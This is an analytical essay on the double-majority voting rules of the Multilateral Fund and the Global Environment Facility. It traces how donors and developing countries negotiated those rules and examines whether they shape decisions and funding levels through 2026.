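The Council votes on amendments first, starting with the one furthest from the original proposal. The chair draws a member's name by lot and calls the roll alphabetically from there. Each member announces a yes, a no, an abstention or non-participation for the states in their constituency. Nobody may speak between the start of the vote and the result, except about the voting process, but members may explain their votes before or afterwards.

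### The two funds compared

The figures for the Multilateral Fund assume that every member votes.

| | Multilateral Fund: Executive Committee | Multilateral Fund: Meeting of the Parties | GEF Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 7 Article 5 and 7 non-Article 5 members | 147 Article 5 and 50 non-Article 5 votes | No groups in the count: 186 Participants, counted by number and by contributions |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds (10 of 14), with a majority of each group (4 of 7) | Two-thirds (132 of 197), with a majority of each group (74 and 26) | 60% of all Participants (112 of 186) and 60% of total contributions |
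| Abstentions | Left out, so fewer votes are needed | Left out, so fewer votes are needed | Same effect as a no |
| Who can block | Any 5 members, or 4 from the same group | Any 66 Parties, or 25 non-Article 5 Parties | Any 75 Participants, or donors with more than 40% of contributions |
| Can one state block alone? | No | No | Only if it has made more than 40% of all contributions |

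## Why did donors and recipients accept these rules?

Donors and recipients each accepted less power than they wanted because they needed each other's cooperation. Recipients had more bargaining power in the ozone talks because two countries could have undone much of the treaty's effect by not joining.

### London, June 1990

When the Montreal Protocol's Parties met in London in June 1990, China and India were among 42 states that attended without belonging to the treaty, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The two countries had roughly two billion people between them, many of whom did not yet own a refrigerator, so their use of ozone-depleting chemicals could grow considerably. The treaty limited developing countries to 0.3 kilograms per person per year, but China and India would have had no limit if they stayed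 outside it. Even at that limit, two billion people would consume 600,000 tonnes a year, about half of the 1.16 million tonnes that Down To Earth's *The road ahead* gives for consumption in 1986.

The Protocol already restricted trade in chlorofluorocarbons with countries outside it. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the restrictions were meant to stop producers from moving their factories to those countries. But China and India had large home markets and could make the chemicals themselves, so the restrictions put less pressure on them than on smaller countries.

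At an earlier ozone conference in London, both governments had challenged industrialised countries to set up a fund to pay for the switch to more expensive substitutes, and had indicated that they would find it difficult to sign without one, according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education.

The United States at first opposed a fund that needed new money, arguing that the World Bank could cover the cost with money it already had. It changed its position shortly before the London meeting, after Margaret Thatcher and others urged President Bush to do so. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), delegates generally agreed that this removed the biggest obstacle. Developing countries were still dissatisfied because they wanted more say over how the fund would spend its money.

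Delegates expected the programme to cost about $240 million over its first three years. China estimated its share at about $40 million, close to UNEP's figure. The Parties set up a three-year interim fund of $160 million and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, shows that a year later they raised the fund to $200 million, at a meeting that also welcomed China's announcement that it would join. The increase equalled China's estimate of its costs. India joined in 1992, the year the fund became permanent.

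The United States wanted the World Bank to manage the money, but the Parties put the Executive Committee in charge. Donors thus gave up the control they would have had through the Bank's board, and in return recipients gave up the control their numbers would have given them under one country, one vote. Recipients also agreed to stop using the main chemicals by 2010. Jakobeit considers the money, which came entirely from developed countries, a victory for developing countries, and the voting rule a compromise.

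Donors also worried that the fund would become a precedent for climate change, where the costs could be far larger. Article 10 therefore includes a clause that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems. Developing countries still cited the fund as a model two years later, when they negotiated over the GEF.

Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, had clashed with industrialised countries over the revisions. At the end of the London meeting she told delegates that they had met many of India's concerns and that she would urge her government to join, the Los Angeles Times reported on 30 June 1990. China had made a similar announcement the day before.

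### A pilot fund in the World Bank's hands

The GEF began in September 1989, when the French finance minister proposed giving the World Bank extra money for environmental projects and promised 900 million francs over three years. Germany supported him, and the Bank worked out the details. Nine of the 27 delegations at the last round of talks, in Paris in November 1990, came from developing countries. Most of the negotiators worked for finance ministries or closely with them, according to Sjoberg.

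The Global Environment Facility began as a three-year pilot with about $1 billion and very few formal rules. The World Bank held the money, prepared the agendas for members' meetings and ran most of the investment projects. UNEP and the UN Development Programme had smaller roles. Every member, rich or poor, had to contribute at least SDR 4 million. The designers hoped this would make all members partners instead of dividing them into donors and recipients, but the requirement kept many poor countries out.

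Critics attacked the arrangement almost at once. Environmental groups had long objected to the Bank's projects, and one campaigner compared giving it the money to asking a fox to guard a chicken house. Developing countries also distrusted the Bank, and they objected to how few problems the GEF covered and to its reliance on voluntary contributions. Even UNEP, which helped to run the pilot, left the GEF off its list of feasible ways to finance the planned biodiversity convention. In 1991 UNEP proposed a separate fund with a board like the Multilateral Fund's.

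Many developing countries wanted a Green Fund that would be much larger than the GEF and also cover their national needs. Officials preparing the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro estimated that developing countries would need $125 billion a year to carry out its programme. Rich countries refused to create such a fund and offered a reformed GEF instead.

The conventions on climate change and biodiversity gave recipients a way to insist on reform. In May 1992, negotiators of both treaties chose the GEF to handle their finances, but only on an interim basis and on the condition that its members restructure it. The climate convention required the GEF to open its membership to all states, and the biodiversity convention called for democratic and transparent governance. Developing countries held a majority in both conventions and could have looked for another fund if the GEF's members had not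 met these conditions. Without the conventions, the GEF would have struggled to find a role after its pilot phase.

Developing countries also had few other sources of new money. At Rio, the World Bank's president had promised to seek an "Earth Increment", an environmental addition to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The increment depended on donors giving the fund more than the $18 billion needed to match its previous round, and they barely matched it. By the end of 1992, the GEF was the only likely source of substantial new money from the Rio bargain.

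### The voting formulas they rejected

By April 1992, GEF members had ruled out copying either the UN or the World Bank, and they spent the next two years looking for something in between.

At a meeting in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, in December 1992, most countries supported a governing body with 30 seats, split equally between developed and developing countries. Down To Earth's *Caught in legal limbo* describes a plan to require a simple majority in each group, with a special vote as a last resort in disputes over how to allocate money. One version gave a veto to donors that had supplied a certain share of the money. The other required the support of three-quarters of all seats.

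The three-quarters version would have worked much like a double majority in two groups. Three-quarters of 30 seats, rounded up, is 23, so a group voting all 15 of its seats together would have needed eight more from the other group, the smallest majority of its 15 seats. Later that month, Malaysia's ambassador, Razali Ismail, recommended that developing countries ask for an equal split like the Multilateral Fund's if consensus failed.

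At a meeting in Rome in March 1993, rich countries proposed a single count in which each state would receive the same number of basic votes, plus extra votes for its contributions. Several of them wanted half of all votes to be basic and half to depend on contributions. Developing countries rejected any weighting by contribution and asked for decisions by a simple or qualified majority of states. The meeting ended without agreement.

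Recipients disliked the single count because donors who supplied all the money would hold more than half of the votes, however many recipients joined. In the invented fund with three donors and seven recipients, the donors would hold all the votes based on money (half of the total) and three-tenths of the basic votes (the other half), which comes to 65 percent. With today's GEF membership, the 37 non-recipients would hold about 60 percent.

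Developing countries began to favour a double majority in Beijing in May 1993. Sjoberg explains that they hoped for a large fund and realised that linking votes to contributions gave donors a reason to pay more. Because a double majority counts states and money separately, recipients could accept this incentive without letting donors outvote them. The India Environment Portal's *How the South lost its morality in Beijing* criticises the double vote as a donor scheme to give everyone a vote but keep a veto for those who paid. The rule did give donors a veto, but the single count that European countries still preferred in Beijing would have let donors pass decisions without any recipient's support.

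By the end of 1993, the remaining dispute over voting was about the size of the majority. Developing countries wanted more than half in both counts, while rich countries wanted between 60 and 75 percent. The table uses today's 186 members for the count by states and the contributions promised in 1994 for the count by money.

| Majority required in both counts | Recipients needed if all 37 non-recipients vote yes | Example of donors that could block together |
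|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 57 of 149 | United States, Japan and Germany |
| 60% | 75 of 149 | United States and Japan |
| 75% | 103 of 149 | United States and Italy |

Donors wanted a higher threshold because it made it easier for a few of them to block a decision. But it also protected recipients. Under the simple majority that recipients asked for, rich countries could have passed a decision with the support of only 57 recipients, even if the other 92 voted no.

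### Failure at Cartagena, agreement at Geneva

Developing countries would cooperate on the new rules only if the fund was large, and donors would contribute only if the rules were acceptable to them. In Beijing, countries had discussed a fund of $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion. By November 1993, the US delegation could find only about $100 million a year. France and Germany had tied their contributions to the American share, so the target for the whole fund fell to $2 billion. Developing countries accepted the lower figure but warned that any further cut could end the talks.

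The negotiators met in Cartagena in December, hoping to finish. They still had to settle the size of the majority, how often the Assembly would meet, how many seats each group would have on the Council, and who would chair the Council's meetings. Both sides were ready to compromise on the majority and the Assembly. The chair was the hardest to settle, because rich countries wanted the GEF's chief executive and developing countries wanted to elect one of the Council's members.

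Rich countries first proposed 14 seats for themselves, 14 for developing countries and two for eastern Europe, with the chief executive as chair. On the last day, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they offered developing countries either 15 seats and a shared chair, or 17 seats with the chief executive as chair. (Sjoberg's figures imply 16 seats in the second offer.) While developing countries discussed the offers, France withdrew its support, and Germany followed. France threatened to reduce its contribution unless the others returned to the original proposal.

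The Bulletin's account focuses on Council seats, but Sjoberg believes European governments were mainly unhappy about how donors had divided the cost. *Global environment fund grinds to a halt* (Deen 1993) reported that Razali, who coordinated the developing countries' position on the GEF, blamed the donors for the failure. Nobody appears to have walked out over the double majority itself.

The talks resumed in Geneva on 14 March 1994 in a different format. In Cartagena, each bloc had sent seven countries to a contact group, which made it hard for anyone to make concessions without losing face. In Geneva, one negotiator from each bloc met privately with the GEF's chairman, Mohamed El-Ashry. Algeria's ambassador, Rabah Hadid, represented developing countries, and Robert Ainscow of the United Kingdom represented the donors.

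After a day and a half with little progress, the negotiators asked El-Ashry for a proposal. His two-page proposal included the split of seats, the 60 percent majorities and the shared chair that the Council still has. They adjusted the details and finished at three in the morning on 16 March. Donors then promised $2,023 million, according to Hansard (1994).

The developing countries' journal described the arrangements as far from ideal but probably the best available. Some delegates from rich countries were pleased, but one told Sjoberg that they had given away too much. France pledged slightly less than it had given to the pilot and soon set up its own French Global Environment Facility, which it could control alone.

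### Did the voting rule bring developing countries in?

Jakobeit claims that the double majority brought developing countries "back on board" in the GEF. A rival view is that countries joined these agreements because they received money and more time, and would have joined under many other voting rules.

Money had more effect than extra time in persuading developing countries to join the ozone treaty. The 1987 treaty already let them delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still stayed out. Both governments had asked for a fund, and delegates in London saw the American change of mind on funding as the main breakthrough. Down To Earth describes the fund as pivotal in persuading developing countries to ratify. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the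 fund and the guidelines for sharing substitute technologies.

The technology also made agreement easier. The Los Angeles Times argued in July 1990 that success had been possible largely because practical substitutes were nearly ready and only a few chemicals needed replacing. Recipient countries that joined were accepting a change their industries could make, and donors would pay the extra cost.

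Voting power still mattered in London, since developing countries kept asking for more say after the United States had agreed to pay. But the money and the voting rule were part of the same package. According to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, a British minister told the Parties in 1991 that 17 countries had joined since the London meeting. Those countries all knew about both the money and the voting rule, so the number that joined cannot show which mattered more.

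The GEF offers better evidence that money was not enough. Its pilot had about $1 billion, but most developing countries opposed using it to finance the new conventions while donors and the World Bank controlled it. At Geneva, these countries described the decision-making system as their main priority. Membership figures are weaker evidence, because GEF members had dropped the SDR 4 million entry fee in December 1992, and Sjoberg credits this with increasing participation well before countries agreed on the voting rule.

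Jakobeit's claim is therefore too strong if it means that this particular rule was decisive. At different times, developing countries asked for one vote per country, an equal split between two groups, and a simple majority in two counts. They accepted a double majority in Beijing partly because they expected it to bring in more money. The evidence better supports the view that they needed some protection against being outvoted by donors, which several rules could have provided.

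### What made the bargains possible

Both bargains depended on mutual need. In the ozone talks, donors knew which two countries they most wanted to join and could estimate what each country's participation would cost. No single recipient had as much influence in the GEF talks as those two countries had in the ozone talks. Developing countries instead gained influence by negotiating together and through their majority in the conventions that the GEF was intended to serve.

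New money gave recipients a reason to accept less than full control. A 2001 article by Streck, quoted by Jakobeit, found that recipients were unwilling to plan for global problems without it. If donors had only relabelled existing aid, recipients would have taken on new obligations with no extra money to pay for them.

Donors were willing to share control partly because each fund had a narrow purpose. The Multilateral Fund paid the extra cost of replacing a short list of chemicals. The GEF paid the extra cost of projects on climate change, biodiversity, international waters and the ozone layer, and could also pay for related work on land degradation. Its $2 billion over three years was about half a percent of the $125 billion a year that officials had estimated for the Rio programme. Donors refused even to discuss a Green Fund on that scale, in which recipients would have had far more power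 if each country had one vote.

Finally, both sides already recognised the two groups. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol had listed its developing countries in 1989, a year before they gave each group a separate majority. In the GEF, some negotiators tried to avoid a split by proposing that developed and developing countries share seats. But the developing countries were used to negotiating as a bloc at the United Nations, and by 1993 they did the same in the GEF. The GEF's final voting rule did not divide members into groups, but the groups made it possible to negotiate that rule. Hadid and Ainscow could settle the last disputes in a private room because each bloc had chosen one of them to speak for it.

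## Does the rule matter if votes are not taken?

Neither fund is known to have used its double majority in a formal vote. The rule can still affect decisions if members and staff drop proposals they expect would lose a vote. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and one attempt to measure the effect in the GEF found little change in how the fund spent its money.

### The voting record

Ten years after the GEF adopted its rule, Jakobeit reported that its Council had never voted. Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney (2011), in *Principles or Principals*, found that it still had not done so by June 2011, although members had once come "to the brink" of a vote over how to divide money among recipients. The GEF's summary of the June 2026 meeting records no formal vote on any of the 18 decisions. The Council has since chosen a new chief executive, Diego Mesa Puyo, but the GEF's announcement did not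 say whether members had voted. These sources do not cover the years between 2011 and 2026, so they do not prove that the Council has never voted.

The evidence for the Multilateral Fund is thinner. Jakobeit wrote in 2004 that consensus had been the norm in its Executive Committee from the start, and that once the Committee began work, donors and recipients found their earlier worries about the voting system largely irrelevant. Slides reposted online, *The Multilateral Fund Governance, Business Model, Access*, state that decisions "have always been taken by consensus". Confirming this would require checking the meeting reports, and the Fund's *Past Executive Committee Meetings* lists 98 meetings up to June 2026.

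Procedure explains part of this. A motion in the GEF has to wait until the next meeting for a formal vote, and the scholar Ngaire Woods, whom Jakobeit quotes, called the process "rather cumbersome". The GEF's leaders also disliked voting on principle. They cited a 1943 note on the planned International Monetary Fund, in which John Maynard Keynes predicted that voting power would matter little in practice and that an organisation that voted on everything would soon break down.

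### Counting votes that nobody casts

Woods argued in 1998 that the GEF's voting rule has an effect even when members don't vote. In her account, members reach consensus through "informal tallies" of how each would vote, based on the opinions they hear around the table.

Suppose that all 37 non-recipients and 60 of the 149 recipients speak in favour of stricter conditions for grants. They contribute nearly all the money but number only 97 states, 15 short of the 112 they need. Anyone counting can see that the proposal would fail a vote, so its supporters have to win over at least 15 more recipients or give up. If votes depended on money alone, the supporters would win easily, and they could wait for the other 89 recipients to give in.

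The possibility of a vote also weakens a state that objects alone. Under strict consensus, one state can hold out until it gets a concession. If everyone knows it would lose a vote, it has less reason to hold out, although in the GEF it could still cause months of delay.

The World Bank's board rarely votes either, and its defenders say that consensus lets a developing country win an argument on its merits even if it lacks the votes. Jakobeit counters that a good chair will include some of the minority's points, but the majority's view prevails, and everyone in the room knows it. Developing countries have attacked the Bank's voting system since the late 1960s. Their persistence suggests they thought votes mattered even in a body that seldom takes them, though they may also have resented unequal votes as a sign of lower status.

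Expected votes can affect a project long before the Council discusses it. According to Marcoux and colleagues, staff at the GEF and its agencies know that either donors or recipients could block a project. They hear from member governments while designing projects, and they routinely reject some before the Council sees them. A veto like this would not appear in the voting record, but it should affect which projects the GEF funds.

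### Did the GEF's spending change?

Marcoux and colleagues looked for that effect using principal-agent theory, which is about how those who delegate a task control those who carry it out. In the GEF, member states delegate projects to bodies such as the World Bank. The 1994 agreement gave recipients much more voting power while the fund's purpose stayed the same, so under the theory, spending should have moved towards what recipients wanted.

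The paper assumes that recipients prefer projects that help their economies or local environments, such as clean water and erosion control, and that donors prefer projects with global benefits, such as lower carbon emissions. It also assumes that recipients would rather work with UN agencies than with the World Bank, where they have fewer votes.

To test this, the researchers classified the GEF's projects from 1991 to 2008 by their effect on the environment. "Dirty" projects harm it, at least in the long run, and include road building and electricity transmission. The GEF sometimes adds money to such projects to reduce the damage. "Brown" projects help the local environment, and "green" projects help the region or the world. They compared 1991–1995 with 1996–2008, counting 1995 in the earlier period because projects often take two years to develop and many approved that year dated from before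 the reform.

| Measure | Expected change | 1991–1995 | 1996–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty projects, share of all projects | Rise | 5% | 4% |
| Brown projects, share of all projects | Rise | About 1 in 5 | About 1 in 4 |
| Brown projects, share of money | Rise | 24% | 17% |
| Green money for every dollar of brown | Fall | $2.50 | $4.03 |
| Projects run by the World Bank alone | Fall | 30% | 19% |
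| Money for projects run by the World Bank alone | Fall | 39.1% | 38.9% |

Recipients got somewhat more brown projects, but those projects received a smaller share of the money. The World Bank's share of projects fell, as expected after the GEF added seven other agencies between 1999 and 2001, but the Bank's share of the money hardly changed. The GEF first paid for work on land degradation, a priority for recipients, in 2003, more than six years after the UN's desertification treaty took effect. But it began paying for work on long-lasting toxic chemicals in 2001, three years before the treaty on those chemicals took effect.

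The paper also examined how much GEF money each of 104 countries received relative to the size of its economy. It assumed that donors care more than recipients about sending money to well-run governments, so it predicted that such governments would lose some of their advantage after 1994. The results did not clearly show this. More corrupt countries received less in both periods, by a similar margin, although the later estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Democracies did better after the reform, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Countries with stronger bureaucracies received less in both periods, perhaps because some GEF money was meant to build up weak ones.

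The researchers concluded that donors' interests still explained most of what the GEF did. They described the paper as an early draft and said they might not yet have the right evidence or models. The comparison is also a weak test of the voting rule, because it includes no similar fund that kept its old rule, and the GEF's membership, agencies and treaties all changed in the same years. It has only 157 projects from the pilot phase, compared with 2,051 from afterwards.

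The prediction is also a demanding test of the rule, because recipients who wanted more money for clean water could not get it by outvoting the donors. A double majority should help recipients block changes they oppose more than it helps them win changes they want, and a study of average spending could easily miss this blocking effect.

The near-vote that Marcoux and colleagues mention is more revealing, because recipients did oppose the change at issue. It concerned the Resource Allocation Framework, a plan to steer money towards countries with better records of governance. The United States pressed for the plan, with support from the United Kingdom and France. Recipients widely opposed it, and Germany and the Netherlands sided with them. Recipients made up most of the membership and could have blocked the plan by voting together, but the Council adopted it by consensus. According to the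 paper, the plan's supporters had threatened to withhold money from the fund.

### Objecting without a vote

The Council's June 2026 meeting shows how a large donor can object without calling a vote. The Council approved 16 projects as a package. According to footnotes in the GEF's summary, the United States "opposes and therefore does not join" any decision to support three of them, in Sudan, Eritrea and Zimbabwe. For Sudan, it cited its policy on countries with a pattern of gross human rights violations. It also declined to join the consensus on the budget of the GEF's evaluation office and on four other projects, citing its America First foreign policy for the four projects.

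The seven projects accounted for about $61 million of the $130 million in the package, before agency fees. The Council approved all seven and the evaluation budget.

Under the usual definition of consensus, a formal objection would have meant that the Council could approve these projects only by a vote. The Council instead treated the United States as standing aside. This allows a government to record its opposition, which may be all its domestic policies require, while the other members go ahead.

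The United States would probably have lost a vote. If its share of total contributions is still close to the 22 percent it promised in the first round, it would have needed other donors with more than 18 percent to block the projects. The footnotes record no objection from any other country. That fits Woods's account, in which members don't demand votes they expect to lose. But the United States may never have wanted to stop the projects, in which case the voting rule made no difference.

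The $7.3 million project in Sudan aims to improve livelihoods and the management of natural resources in the north of the country. The Council's approval in June did not release the money. Council members asked to see the final documents first for six projects, including this one. They then have four weeks to send any concerns to the chief executive, who decides whether to endorse the project. If it is endorsed, the agency in charge, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, can give final approval. The United States can therefore object again, but it would need three other Council members to force a review.

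The Eritrean project has to go through the same extra step, but the Zimbabwean project does not. The other four projects on the list include ones in Malaysia and Botswana that the United States did not object to, so being listed does not mean that the Council had doubts about a project.

### Seven years of talks on what to pay

The Multilateral Fund had a longer disagreement, over money that every recipient had a stake in. When the Montreal Protocol's Parties added hydrofluorocarbons to the treaty in 2016, they asked the Executive Committee to write guidelines on how the fund would pay for cutting them, and to do so within two years. The Committee began discussions in 2017 and agreed on most of the guidelines in December 2024, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025).

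The guidelines set a maximum payment for each kilogram of hydrofluorocarbons that a factory stops using. The limit is $13.76 for makers of household refrigerators, so a factory that gives up 100 tonnes a year could receive almost $1.4 million. Raising the limit by one dollar could increase the payment to that factory alone by up to $100,000.

The Committee also had to decide whether the fund should pay for a second conversion. Some factories had switched from ozone-depleting chemicals to hydrofluorocarbons, in some cases with the fund's money, and now had to switch again. Donors could object to paying twice, while recipients could answer that the factories had adopted the substitute the fund was willing to finance at the time.

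UNEP's report doesn't explain why nobody called a vote, but one possible reason is that a proposal needed a majority in each group to pass. If donors and recipients disagreed as groups, a vote would have failed and left the Committee without guidelines, just as the lack of consensus did.

If only two or three members were holding out, the others could have outvoted them, but nobody did so in seven years. If the opposition was always large enough to block a decision, the double majority shaped the talks by making a vote pointless. If members instead preferred to wait rather than outvote a colleague whose cooperation they would need at the next meeting, the habit of consensus mattered more than the rule.

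The Committee also made the delay easier to accept by settling some questions early. In 2023 it agreed how to fund work on repairing and maintaining cooling equipment, which matters most to countries with little or no manufacturing. The smallest users would each receive $135,000 to $360,000, depending on their consumption, and 20 percent more if they made a firmer commitment to reduce it.

The final terms gave something to each side. The fund will pay for second conversions, and small factories can receive 32 or 40 percent more per kilogram than large ones. To limit the cost to donors, the guidelines exclude manufacturing capacity added after the start of 2020 or 2024, depending on the country. Countries must also promise to make the first 10 percent cut in consumption without asking for more money. A double majority should encourage this kind of compromise, but a unanimity rule would too,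 so the outcome does not show that the double majority produced it.

Two questions remained open after December 2024. The first was how to set the starting point, which determines how much of a country's consumption the fund will pay to eliminate. The second was how to subtract reductions in repair and maintenance from that amount in countries with higher consumption. The Committee agreed on a method for the first in May 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully* (2025). UNEP's August 2025 report mentions no decision on the second.

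That November, the Committee's chair, Alessandro Guiliano Peru, told the Parties in *Presentation of the work of the Executive Committee* (2025) that the Committee had concluded negotiations on funding levels. He listed manufacturing and the starting point, but not the calculation for repair and maintenance. The main dispute is therefore over, and the fund is paying for cuts. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Committee approved plans to reduce hydrofluorocarbons in 12 countries. But some bargaining will soon restart, because the Committee plans to revisit payments for repair and maintenance in 2028 and the level of the starting point in 2029.

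### Staff, expertise and silence

Recipients can use their veto only if they know when a proposal would harm them. Staff at the GEF and the World Bank told Jakobeit that judging this takes a lot of technical knowledge, and that not every Council member from a developing country had it or was interested enough to acquire it. He found that influence in discussions depended on money, preparation and the quality of support staff. Independent evaluations had also found that many recipient countries understood the GEF poorly.

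The workload is heavy for a government with a small environment ministry. In June 2026, the GEF Council made 18 decisions in four days, and a single decision covered all 16 projects. Later that month, the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee approved 149 projects and activities in five days. Environmental groups can attend GEF Council meetings and often help developing countries there, but a small delegation still has to choose which papers to read closely.

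Changes of personnel add to the problem. Jakobeit mentions them in the GEF, and something similar happens in the Multilateral Fund. Belgium, Japan and the United States sat on its Executive Committee in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but Cuba was the only recipient to sit in all three years. Rotating seats gives more recipients a turn, but their representatives have less time to learn the details of a long dispute such as the one over cost guidelines. Outgoing representatives can make up for some of this by briefing their successors.

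Recipients also tend to enter decisions late. Jakobeit points out that officials often make the important choices when they define a problem and set the agenda. The World Bank's directors work there continuously and can, at least in theory, influence a proposal while staff are still writing it. GEF Council members normally meet twice a year and must also follow guidance from the environmental conventions. By the time a proposal reaches them, staff may have discarded the version recipients would have preferred, and recipients cannot restore it by vetoing the proposal.

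Consensus makes these weaknesses more serious because a member who says nothing, having had no time to study a new policy, is treated as agreeing to it. In a formal GEF vote, that member could abstain, and the abstention would count against the policy.

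## Do equal votes give recipients a say over how much money there is?

A double majority helps recipients block spending they oppose, but it gives them much less influence over how much money a fund has. In the Multilateral Fund, recipients vote on the total but cannot raise it without donors' consent. In the GEF, each donor decides what to pledge, and nobody votes on the sum. Both funds ended up with less in 2026 than in their previous rounds.

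### Who decides the total

The Meeting of the Parties sets the Multilateral Fund's budget for three years at a time. Article 10 of the Protocol bases each donor's share on the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's regular budget among its members mainly by national income. Because developing countries do not have to pay, the Parties scale up the donors' percentages to cover the whole sum. If donors accounted for 60 percent of the UN scale, for example, a donor with 3 percent of it would pay about 5 percent of the fund's new money, or $18 million out of $360 million over three years.

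A formula largely fixes each donor's share, so countries bargain over the total. Either group can reject a budget, but if recipients reject it as too small, donors owe nothing new. If, for example, donors offer $360 million and recipients hold out for $700 million, the fund has only its unspent money until the two sides agree.

The GEF raises money in four-year rounds called replenishments. Donors lead the talks, which cover pledges, spending priorities and policy reforms. The World Bank, which holds the money, then adopts a final resolution. When the latest package reached the GEF Council, members welcomed it, took note of the summary and endorsed the spending plans, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 31 May 2026* (2026). Even a formal vote of all 186 Participants could not have forced a government to pledge more.

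### The Multilateral Fund gets $695 million

The Parties began preparing the 2027–2029 round a year ahead by asking their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of volunteer experts, how much money developing countries would need. *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that donors at the November 2025 meeting wanted the study to cover only the cuts the treaty requires. Recipients also wanted it to cover work such as energy efficiency and the disposal of old chemicals. The two sides agreed that the panel would consider all the Parties' decisions but base its method on compliance with the treaty.

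The panel's first estimate, in May 2026, was $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. It later lowered this to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica (2026) reported from the talks in Kigali, Rwanda. Early on 7 November, the Parties settled on $695 million. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is carried over.

The total is 57 percent of the panel's low estimate and 41 percent of its high one. It is also 28 percent below the record $965 million for 2024–2026 (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). New contributions are 24 percent below the $475 million that donors agreed to pay for 2021–2023 (IISD, *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*, 2022).

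The Ozone Secretariat describes the support as adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the sum did not reflect countries' real and growing needs.

Donors had set out their reasons in July, at a preparatory meeting in Bangkok. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on how much of the chemicals countries used, not the maximum they were allowed. Australia and the United States argued that the previous round had far exceeded what recipients needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent. The United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist", and had already told the Parties in 2025 that the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much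 more than half of the previous round's money.

China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye replied that developing countries' needs were growing and that the budget should match the panel's findings. Several others listed costs they thought the panel should include, such as digital tools and the recovery of used refrigerants. Small countries complained about fixed costs. Cuba pointed out that a country using very little refrigerant still has to pay for things like training, so its cost per kilogram is high. It asked for the panel's findings on small users to feed into the Executive Committee's 2028 review of payments. The European Union, Canada and the United States objected, and the meeting closed the item without action.

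The $335 million in unspent money carried over, about 35 percent of the 2024–2026 budget, supports the donors' case but does not prove that recipients needed less. The Executive Committee did not settle most of its payment rules for hydrofluorocarbons until the first year of that round was almost over. Factories had little reason to plan a conversion before they knew what the fund would pay, so the delay may explain part of the underspending. If so, the long dispute over spending gave donors an argument for contributing less.

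The panel's estimate may also have been too high. The panel assumed that all 19 developing countries that had not yet accepted controls on hydrofluorocarbons would do so, which it conceded was optimistic. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns for faster cuts, recommended a budget similar to the previous $965 million. The final budget was $270 million below that recommendation and $535 million below the panel's low estimate.

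A smaller budget now may only postpone the cost. The panel expects developing countries to need $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030–2032. If its low estimate for 2027–2029 was right and the $535 million shortfall carries over, that range would rise to about $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. Recipients would then need donors to provide more than double the 2027–2029 budget as their own deadlines approached.

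### The GEF's pledges fall as well

Donors announced initial pledges of $3.9 billion to the Global Environment Facility (GEF) in April 2026 (GEF, 2026). Governments had confirmed $3.3 billion of this by the end of May (IPS, *GEF Council Welcomes New Green Pledges, Highlights Old Access Barriers*, 2026). In October, allAfrica reported a total of nearly $4.4 billion after announcements by the United Kingdom, Spain and Uzbekistan. Spain's €50 million was 60 percent more than it gave last time, and Uzbekistan's $4.5 million was its first pledge to the GEF.

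The October total was still about 17 percent below the $5.33 billion donors had pledged for 2022–2026. It could rise further, because countries may now add pledges throughout the four years. Several Council members said in May they were disappointed with the smaller sum.

Donors gave fewer detailed reasons than they did for the Multilateral Fund, because each only had to announce its own figure. A World Bank official told the Council that it was a very difficult moment for development aid. Donors also want more countries to share the cost, and a new Council working group will look at the donor base, among other things. One member argued that large economies should no longer receive GEF money.

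IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that the United States withdrew from similar multilateral climate funds, including from commitments it had already made. The United States kept its seat on the GEF Council despite its arrears.

### Arrears, earmarks and separate funds

A donor can agree to a budget and then not pay its share. When the GEF closed its 2022–2026 round, it had committed 97 percent of the money it had planned to spend. Its interim chief executive said donors had pledged the other 3 percent but the money was not yet available. The GEF approved $4.64 billion of projects in that round, so 3 percent of the plan is roughly $140 million. US arrears from the same round were about as large in 2025 and may account for much of the gap.

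When a donor falls behind on its contributions, less money is available to recipients, even though no one has voted to reduce it. The Council can decide which projects to delay, but it cannot collect the unpaid money, and the donor keeps nearly all its voting weight.

A donor can earmark its money for one region or one kind of project before recipients get a say, and the fund must then accept the condition or lose the offer. In May 2026, Rob Walton's foundation offered to match up to $50 million of GEF spending on protected areas in Africa. The GEF gets the full gift only if it spends $50 million of its own on them. Recipients elsewhere could object, but they would be turning down $50 million for African countries.

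Donors can also put money into a separate fund with a narrower purpose. Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Sweden pledged nearly $39 million in December 2025 to two GEF-run climate funds, one of them for the least developed countries, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *GEF stakes $372m on tackling environmental challenges in Nigeria, others*. A larger example is the Global Biodiversity Framework Fund, which the GEF launched in August 2023 at the request of the biodiversity convention's members. By October 2026, 14 national and two regional governments had committed $446 million to it, and Germany planned to add €50 million by the end of the year.

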